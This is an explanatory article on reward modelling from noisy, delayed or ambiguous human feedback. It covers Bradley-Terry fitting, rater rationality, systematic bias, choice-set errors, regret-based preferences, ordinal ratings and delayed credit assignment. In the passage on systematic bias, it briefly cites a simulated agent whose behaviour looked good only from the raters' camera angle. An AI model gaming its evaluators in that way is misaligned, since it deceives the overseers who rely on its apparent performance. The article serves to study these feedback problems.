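# Interpreting noisy, delayed or ambiguous human feedback in reward modelling

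## How a reward model learns from human judgements

A reward model learns from human judgements to give a numerical score to an AI system's output or behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use that score to train a second model, the policy, until its outputs score well. The policy is the AI system itself, seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. For a chatbot, it is the language model that writes the answers.

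Reward modelling suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its case for the method on two assumptions: that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. A reward model also saves human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to chatbot-style instructions.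 Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In 2026, human judgement is one of several sources of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers trained reward models alongside rule-based checks, which compare a final answer with the known correct one, and AI judges, which are language models that apply written scoring criteria. Automatic checks work well for mathematics and code but don't cover other qualities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages in its answers. Its developers added demonstrations and preference-based training to the final stages of its successor. Lambert (2025),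 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as mostly useful for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Human feedback is therefore used mainly where no automatic check exists, which is also where wrong labels are hardest to spot.

### From one click to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the policy writes two answers. Answer A says in three lines to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and use a wool detergent. Answer B is longer and sounds more confident, but it ends by recommending a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. A rater (either a paid annotator or an ordinary user) reads both and clicks A. The system stores a preference label, which consists of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It does not record how sure the rater was or why they chose A.

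To learn from that label, the developers need a feedback model, an assumption about how a person's underlying judgement produces the recorded signal. The standard one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When answers A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters choose A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1 and 88% when it is higher by 2. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks the answer whose reward looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

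Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. For each label the reward model pays a loss of

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which is small when the model already gave the chosen answer a clear lead. Say both answers start at a score of 0. The predicted chance of the click on A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss pushes $r_A$ up and $r_B$ down, each in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, here 0.5. With a step size of 1 the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, the gap becomes 1, the prediction rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. (In a real network the update goes through shared weights, so the scores of similar answers move too.) If 73 raters in a hundred click A and 27 click B, the upward and downward pushes cancel at a gap of exactly 1, and the score settles there.

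By the same arithmetic, a mistaken label can change the reward model much more than a correct one. When A scores 2 points above B, another click on A widens the gap with a force of 0.12, while a mistaken click on B narrows it with a force of 0.88, about seven times as strong.

Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on rankings from about 40 contractors, using 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had each contractor rank four to nine answers at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

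Then comes the policy. Developers adjust it to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy it started as. With $\lambda$ as the weight of that penalty, the ideal result has a closed form, which Zeng and colleagues give as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer. If the starting policy wrote answers like B four times as often as answers like A, a reward gap of 2 with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the odds of A by 7.4. Of the two kinds, A's share then rises from 20% to 65%. The rater's click has become a habit of the chatbot.

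### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change any predicted choice. This ambiguity does little harm, because rewards that differ by such a constant also lead to the same ideal policy, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved.

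Scale is more troublesome. Raters differ in how closely their choices follow the reward, and the usual way to express this is a rationality coefficient, $\beta$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and at large $\beta$ the rater almost always picks the better answer. But the comparisons determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap between the answers. A careful rater ($\beta = 2$) facing a gap of 1 and a distracted one ($\beta = 0.5$) facing a gap of 4 both choose A 88% of the time. $\beta$ is therefore not identifiable from comparisons alone, however many are collected. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that estimating it requires a calibration reward, meaning some items whose reward is already known. Another option is to fix the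 scale of the reward by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights that make up the reward to sum to one, so that only one pair of weights and choice temperature (the inverse of $\beta$) fits the data. This convention cannot reveal how much the raters really cared, however.

The scale of the rewards matters when the policy is trained, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\lambda$. In the jumper example, doubling the rewards would raise A's share from 65% to 93%. Developers can compensate by tuning $\lambda$ if $\beta$ is the same for every pair, but no single value of $\lambda$ can compensate if $\beta$ varies between pairs.

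Raters may split almost evenly between two answers because the answers are close in value, or because the difference is large but hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent text. Bradley-Terry training assigns a small reward gap in both cases. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this can produce the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters see the flaw in the worst answer easily when comparing it with the middle one, but less clearly when comparing it with the best. At one setting, the best answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time. Although most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, the fitted reward model ranks the middle answer first, even with unlimited data. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fit ranks answers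 by total wins, and the middle answer has 1.28 expected wins against 1.20 for the best.

### Ratings, and training without a reward model

Some datasets contain ratings of single answers, such as 4 out of 5, instead of comparisons. The reward model then learns by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its score and the rating. Ratings supply the level and scale that comparisons lack, but only if raters use the rating scale the same way, and one rater may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that preferences inferred from ratings disagree significantly with those from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

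Researchers have not settled whether ratings or comparisons train the better reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons for answers that already had ratings, so that they could test both approaches on matched data, and they ended up combining the two. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two datasets across many base models and found that regression on ratings did better by a large margin, whereas earlier work had found the two approaches nearly equal on models of about 70 billion parameters. The datasets are not perfectly matched, because the comparison set leaves out pairs that raters could not tell apart, and those pairs are still informative for regression.

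Other methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the closed-form policy above and solves it for the reward. Up to a constant for each question, the reward equals $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the amount by which the policy has raised an answer's probability over the reference. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

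$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. A mislabelled pair with an obvious winner therefore gets heavy weight, and the error affects the policy directly, with no separate reward model to inspect. DPO can also constrain the policy less than RLHF does. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers and one label, which marks the first as better than the second. The DPO loss can be at its minimum even when the policy gives most of its probability to the third answer, for which there are no data.

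### Five faults in the signal

Training moves the predicted share of choices towards the observed share. As labels accumulate, the observed share converges to a fixed value, which extra labels do not change. Extra data can therefore correct a fault in the feedback only if the fault does not shift that value.

Random slips, such as clicking B when meaning to click A, rarely change which answer the reward model scores higher. If raters slip on 10% of labels regardless of content (a flip rate of 0.1), a pair that would have split 88 to 12 splits about 80 to 20. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4, but A still scores higher. Chance might reverse the order with ten labels, but almost never with a thousand. If the flip rate is known, a correction to the loss can also restore the gap to its original size. Slips can be distinguished from the effect of a low rationality coefficient because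 they persist on easy pairs. At a gap of 5, the plain Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose the better answer 99% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps agreement at 95% however wide the gap. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, has separate settings for the rationality constant and the flip probability.

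Systematic bias is different because the errors all lean one way. Suppose answer B deserves a reward 2 lower than A's, but its assured tone adds 3 to its appeal for hurried raters. Then 73% of them choose B, and collecting a million labels only makes the estimate of that 73% more precise. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that raters do favour assertiveness over factuality, which is hard to judge without outside help. They also describe a simulated agent whose behaviour looked good only from the raters' camera angle. Xing shows that a bonus for an answer's style fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, as though it were part of the reward, so checking the fit does not reveal the bias. Detecting it requires a verified set, a small number of labels that experts have checked.

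Raters may also want different things. One may prefer a three-line answer on how to clean a jumper, while another prefers an answer that explains why cold water works, and neither is mistaken. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were alike, that figure would fit a group with a single shared taste in which each member picks the better answer 84% of the time. It would also fit a group that makes no mistakes, in which 84% hold one taste and 16% hold the opposite. Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again would distinguish the two cases, but asking more raters once would not.

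Pooling comparisons can produce a set of preferences that no rater holds. Zeng and colleagues describe three raters who rank three answers 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. By two votes to one, the group prefers answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and a Bradley-Terry fit returns a three-way tie. Xing found a mild form of it in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Differing preferences among raters would explain the excess, as would limited attention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", since the score depends on who was sampled and how the loss combines their comparisons.

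Delayed feedback can be hard to match to the answer it concerns. For example, a user follows a model's advice to wash a jumper on a hot cycle, and the jumper shrinks. The user gives a thumbs-down the next morning, when the conversation has moved on to a soup recipe. If the software attaches each reaction to the latest answer, it penalises the recipe instead of the washing advice. Working out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to is the problem of credit assignment. Collecting more late complaints under the same rule reinforces the wrong association, but recording when each event happened might correct it.

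Finally, even a correctly recorded label can be ambiguous. The click on A might reward its safe advice for wool or its brevity. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training models the choice without capturing which qualities decided it, so the model has to infer them from patterns across similar samples. If the safer answer is also the shorter one in every pair, a reward for safety and a reward for brevity predict the same clicks, and more such pairs will not separate them. *The Missing Coefficients* says that separating them requires pairs in which the qualities vary independently. Developers would learn more from a few comparisons in which the longer answer is safer than from thousands in which the shorter one is.

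## Deciding what a rating, choice or correction means

The Bradley-Terry model covers one kind of signal, a choice between two outputs shown side by side. People also give thumbs-ups, scores out of five and rewritten answers, and sometimes they stop a system halfway through a task. Developers need a feedback model for each of these signals before they can use it to train a reward model. The same record can support different rewards, occasionally opposite ones, depending on what developers assume the person was doing.

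### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general recipe. It treats every signal as a choice that someone made, more or less rationally, from a set of options $C$. Some of the options may never have appeared on a screen. Because rewards attach to behaviour and not to button presses, the recipe also needs a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into something the system does. With $\beta$ as the rationality coefficient, the chance of choosing option $c$ is

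$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

When the options are two displayed answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For other signals the work lies in filling in $C$ and $\psi$:

| Signal | Assumed options | What follows about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing answer A over B | A or B | A probably has the higher reward |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off, or let it run | Stopping here beats the rest of its planned path |
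| Handing back an improved version | The original or the improved one | The improved version has the higher reward |
| Giving an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Behaviour that fits this instruction beats, on average, behaviour that fits the others |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up or down | The output beats, or falls short of, what the person expected |

The instruction row shows why unchosen options matter. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula accounts for this because the option set includes "stand still".

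The last row treats a thumbs-down as a comparison with the behaviour the person expected, instead of the more obvious reading in which a thumbs-up is worth +1 and a thumbs-down −1. Jeon and colleagues base this on studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down for the laundry advice then places it below the answer the user had in mind, which may have been a very good one and which the software has no record of.

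### When the assumed options are wrong

Developers can't observe the implicit set of options a person chose from, so they can assume the wrong one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf.

Suppose a learning system starts out thinking it equally likely that the flashy packet is worth 2 more to the shopper than the plain one, or 2 less. If the system assumes that the shopper compared both packets, with $\beta = 1$, the purchase raises the probability that the shopper values the flashy one more to 88%. If it knows that the shopper saw only the flashy packet, the purchase was certain either way, so the probability stays at 50%.

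Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm done when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. A simulated person chose the best path across a grid containing lava and a goal from one set of options, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another set. The researchers drew six random pairs of sets for each kind of mismatch in each of four grids. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the mistake often left the robot's behaviour unchanged, but the average loss varied. When both sets contained the best path and one set included the other, losses and gains cancelled exactly, because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

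The worst losses came when the robot's options included the best path but the person's did not, and each set held paths that the other lacked. These losses were about ten times the largest found when only one of those conditions held. In the extreme case, the person's best available choice looks to the robot like the worst possible choice under the true reward, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

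A small, natural misunderstanding can also do harm. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a path must end, so they demonstrated a long route that touched lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward.

Such an error leaves the data looking normal unless the person picks an option the system had ruled out. When raters compare displayed answers, a log of what was on the screen answers most of the question, though it can't show whether the rater read both answers to the end.

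### What "good" is measured against

A person who says "good" may be rating the action itself or responding to the learner's improvement. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether the learner's past behaviour changes the feedback people give. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers gave feedback with a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise.

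Workers praised or scolded the dog for the same step depending on how they had seen it behave earlier. In the first two rounds, the researchers scripted the dog to walk straight through the green squares for some workers, take a safe but roundabout route for others, and take the best route for the rest. In the third round, all the workers saw it take the roundabout route. They gave its first step in that round an average score of 9.8 if they had previously seen it walk through the green squares, −18.3 if they had seen it take the roundabout route, and −10.8 if they had seen it take the best route.

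MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected future reward when the policy chooses the first action too. For a chatbot answer that ends the exchange, $Q$ is the reward of that answer and $V$ is the average reward of the answers the policy currently gives.

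The policy can give three answers about the stained wool jumper: a hot wash, a plain cold rinse, or the full treatment of blotting, rinsing and wool detergent. Early in training, it recommends the hot wash and the cold rinse half the time each, and a rater scores a cold-rinse answer +4. Later, it recommends the cold rinse and the full treatment half the time each, and the same rater scores a full-treatment answer +4.

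If the score is a reward for the act, the cold rinse and the full treatment both have a reward of 4, and training on it does not favour the full treatment. If the score measures improvement on the policy's average, the first +4 puts the cold rinse 8 above the hot wash, since the average lies halfway between them. The second +4 puts the full treatment another 8 above the cold rinse. With the hot wash set to 0, the cold rinse then has a reward of 8 and the full treatment 16.

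Both readings fit the two scores exactly. To find out which is right, the developers could show the rater another cold-rinse answer at the later stage. The first reading predicts +4 again, and the second predicts −4. To use the second reading, the developers also need a log of how often the policy was giving each answer when the rating came in, because they cannot convert the score into a reward gap without it.

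The choice of reading also matters after training succeeds. When the policy gives the full treatment 90% of the time, the advantage of that answer shrinks to 0.8, so a rater who praises improvement will praise it less. A system that takes scores as rewards for acts would treat the answer as having got worse. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot unlearning a behaviour for this reason under TAMER, an earlier method which reads scores this way. Their own method, COACH, uses each score as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours.

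The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's history, but it doesn't fit the advantage formula closely. When a dog repeats its usual roundabout step, that step has an advantage of zero, yet it received −18.3. Jeon and colleagues' comparison with an expected behaviour may fit better, if people expected the dog to have improved by its third attempt.

### Total reward or least regret

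Comparisons raise a similar question, which is whether raters judge what happened or how well the system acted. Christiano and colleagues assumed the former. They added up the rewards within each video clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue for the latter. In their model, raters prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the smaller departure from the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

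$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from a given situation. A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero.

One example from Knox and colleagues compares two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall, and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The first clip has a total reward of 0, since nothing bad has happened yet, and the second has −1, so the total-reward model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first. But the first clip starts in a situation worth 0 and ends in one worth −100, which gives it a regret of 100. The second has a regret of 0, because no driver could have done better. The regret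 model therefore predicts that almost everyone will prefer the second, and Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer it too.

The two models also differ in what unlimited data can reveal. Adding the same amount to every step's reward can change the best policy in a task whose length varies, although adding a constant to every answer's reward was harmless when raters compared single answers. If each step earns a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to every step's reward, each step earns +1 and the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons of equal-length clips by total reward cannot distinguish these cases, because the added amount cancels. Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based comparisons, if unlimited and exhaustive, identify a reward function with the same best policies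 as the true one, and that total-reward comparisons lack this guarantee in several settings, including tasks whose length varies.

Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched human preferences. However, raters must recognise good decisions, which is harder without expertise, and they must ignore luck, so that buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even when the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. *SP3O* (2026) uses an intermediate model, in which the rater only needs to understand how events unfold under the policy being shown.

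If developers assume that raters compare total reward when raters actually judge by regret, the fitted scores approximate each action's advantage under the best policy rather than its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), maximising those scores still leads to an equivalent best policy. The mistake may therefore do little harm while the environment stays the same. But advantages depend on what happens next, so scores learned in one environment may mislead in another.

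For a chatbot, the regret and total-reward readings often coincide. Two complete answers to the same question start from the same point and nothing follows them, and Knox and colleagues show that the regret model then reduces to the total-reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the main method for training language models from human feedback can be derived from either model. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still argues that regret is the more natural account, because raters compare an answer with better ones they imagine. The distinction matters more in practice for unfinished answers and single turns of a long conversation, where the point at which the text leaves off makes a difference.

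### Ratings as ordered categories

A rater who gives an answer 4 out of 5 has only placed it above the 3s and below the 5s, but regression treats the rating as a quantity. Suppose one answer receives ratings of 3, 3 and 5 and another receives three 4s. The averages are 3.67 and 4, so the second answer ranks higher. If the top category is relabelled 8 instead of 5, the categories stay in the same order, but the first answer's average rises to 4.67 and it ranks higher instead. The raters' judgements have not changed, so the ranking depends on the numbers the developers assigned to the categories.

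A threshold model avoids fixing the spacing in advance. It assumes that the rater forms an impression on a continuous scale and reports the band into which it falls. If the answer's score is $s$ and the cut-points between bands are $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3 < \zeta_4$, then

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s).$$

With cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 4, an answer with a score of 2 gets a rating of 4 about 61% of the time, a 5 about 12% and a lower rating otherwise. Training fits the cut-points together with the scores, so the data determine the relative widths of the bands.

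*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to comparisons in which raters use a seven-level scale to say how much better one answer is. The difference in reward between the two answers replaces $s$. Earlier methods used hand-chosen numbers for these labels. One required a reward difference of 3 for "significantly better" and 2 for "better", and another multiplied the loss by up to 3 for stronger preferences.

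The middle band of the scale represents ties. If it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, two equally good answers tie 24% of the time, and answers whose rewards differ by 2 tie 11% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, so developers who use it must either discard tied pairs or count each tie as half a win for each answer. Even with a middle band, a tie can mean either that the answers are "about equal" or that the rater is "unsure which is better", and Afsharrad and colleagues use the same label for both. The first is evidence that the reward gap is small, but the second may only show that the question was hard. Giving raters a separate button for each would distinguish them.

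The researchers trained reward models from three base models on two datasets and scored them on two benchmarks, for a total of twelve settings. Their main method had the best average in seven, and one of the hand-tuned methods led in four. The main method was clearly better at predicting preference strength. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models with the older methods and fitted cut-points afterwards, the best figures were 16% and 49%.

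They also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average margin was 0.5, against 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry training. That difference is harder to interpret because their training penalises large cut-points, which may shrink all the score gaps, and the scale of a reward model is arbitrary. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282 on one benchmark, doesn't depend on scale.

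*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the rating categories. At each training step, its method, R4, draws one recorded behaviour from each category, predicts the total reward of each and ranks the predictions. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. If three behaviours have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. True ranks jump as the predicted rewards change, so R4 uses a smoothed version that allows gradual adjustment.

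An earlier rating method pulled every behaviour in a category towards the same predicted reward. R4 lets predicted rewards differ within a category. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that keep the categories in order. Ratings used this way therefore don't determine how far apart the categories' rewards should be.

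In R4's user study, eight people rated recorded movements of two simulated robots. Seven rated a robot arm and six rated a one-legged hopper. Each person gave 100 ratings per robot and chose how many rating categories to use, from 4 to 12. The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings, then trained an agent with each model. On both robots, agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents trained with the earlier method. Participants found the task easy, reporting an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

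This is encouraging evidence from a small sample. Success was measured by each simulator's built-in reward, but participants often gave different ratings to movements that earned similar rewards, so they may have cared about something the reward leaves out. Some participants also put only one movement in a category. Because R4 draws from every category at each step, that movement and any mistake in its rating enter every update.

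### How closely choices follow the reward

Reward-rational choice needs a value for the rationality coefficient, $\beta$, and researchers often use a fixed value, such as 1, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether fitting $\beta$ separately for each kind improves reward learning. Since comparisons alone cannot determine $\beta$, they used calibration tasks. They told participants what reward to pursue, observed how well the participants pursued it, and chose the $\beta$ that best explained the participants' behaviour.

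In simulated grid worlds, one study fitted the coefficient on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When feedback was very noisy, the fitted coefficient gave much better results than the default of 1, and nearly as good as the true value. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, though these biases are systematic, not random. It didn't help when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

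Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta$ set to 1, that mistake counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 that the order is reversed, and with $\beta$ set to 5, it counts as 148 to 1. Setting $\beta$ too low makes the system learn more cautiously, which is easier to repair.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It was particularly helpful when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues had found it best to request demonstrations first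 and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on $\beta$, with comparisons more informative when people are noisy. A careless demonstrator can take any of a great many paths, most of which reveal little, whereas a system can choose two paths to compare so that either answer is informative.

A fitted coefficient will still be slightly wrong, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the effect on the reward gap depends on how evenly the pair divides raters. Suppose some unmodelled habit lowers the share of raters who pick the better answer by one percentage point. For an evenly matched pair, the fitted gap moves by only 0.04. For a pair with a true gap of 8, the share falls from 99.97% to 98.97% and the fitted gap drops to 4.6. If every share stays between 10% and 90%, with and without the habit, a one-point error moves any gap by at most about 0.11. Small errors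 in the feedback model therefore barely change the gap on pairs that divide raters, although they can reverse the order of two nearly equal answers. On one-sided pairs, they can change the size of the gap substantially without reversing the order.

Another approach is to combine several kinds of feedback, in the hope that their errors differ. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. The researchers generated 10,000 items of each kind from known rewards in ten simulated environments, trained a reward model on each set and then trained agents. Descriptions and comparisons between them generally did best, and descriptions were also the most robust to noise. But the software calculated each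 description from its group's average true reward, which human raters don't have access to.

Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but no better than the average single kind in another. In some tasks, agents did almost as well as an expert using a reward model that correlated poorly with the true reward, while in others they did badly using one that correlated well. All of the feedback was simulated, so the study cannot show whether human errors in one kind of feedback offset errors in another.

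### Separating values from irrationality

Each of these feedback models assumes that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process, biases included, that turns values into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

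Three absurd accounts are compatible with any behaviour. The person might value nothing and act this way regardless. They might be perfectly rational and value exactly the actions they took, each for its own sake. Or they might be perfectly irrational and hate those actions, always doing what they consider worst.

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ allows a compact statement of the last case. The choice probability $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$ stays the same if $\beta$ and all the rewards change sign. A rater who wants jumpers to survive and usually picks the better advice therefore produces the same pattern of choices as one who wants them ruined and usually picks the advice that works against that aim. No amount of choice data can distinguish the two, so the second rater has to be ruled out by an assumption, such as requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

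Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such accounts cannot be dismissed as contrived, because they are among the simplest available if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the account. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with human values and human biases, needs a longer program, and reversing both its values and its planner barely lengthens it. This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one. More observation would not help, since they already assume the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation.

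They say the solution is to add assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions, and often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. The assumptions can be modest. For example, assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the reversed rater, but leaves subtler ambiguities, such as whether raters value a confident tone or are misled by it.

Extra data can narrow down the possible explanations for a person's choices. Ghosal and colleagues told participants which reward to pursue, so any departure from it had to come from the planner. This method assumes that people pursue the assigned reward and would make similar errors when pursuing their own. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, are wary of relying on one fixed description of human error, because feedback varies by person and setting and changes over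 time. They say attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

For a chatbot, a verified set can serve the same purpose as the calibration task. If experts have established that the hot-wash answer is wrong and raters still prefer it, the developers can attribute the choice to error rather than to what the raters value. They can then correct for the same error on unverified pairs, provided that raters go wrong there in the same way.

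## Matching late feedback to the behaviour it refers to

All of these feedback models assume that each signal can be matched to the behaviour it refers to. That is a safe assumption when a person compares two answers side by side on a screen. But when people watch a robot or a game-playing agent, their feedback comes a moment after the event, and by then the system has taken several more actions, which makes credit assignment difficult.

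### Sharing a signal among recent steps

TAMER, which treats each score as a reward for the action, includes an early solution to delayed feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people trained agents by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. The agent learns to predict the feedback each action would receive, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris, the agents acted less than once per second, so trainers could respond to each action. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agents acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to respond to each action.

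For fast tasks, TAMER starts from an assumed distribution of human delays. It gives no probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, because people cannot react that quickly. When a signal arrives, the software looks back over the recent steps and gives each one a share of the credit, equal to the probability that the signal was meant for it. If step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share is

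$$p_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the delay. The shares add up to one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, the latest step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

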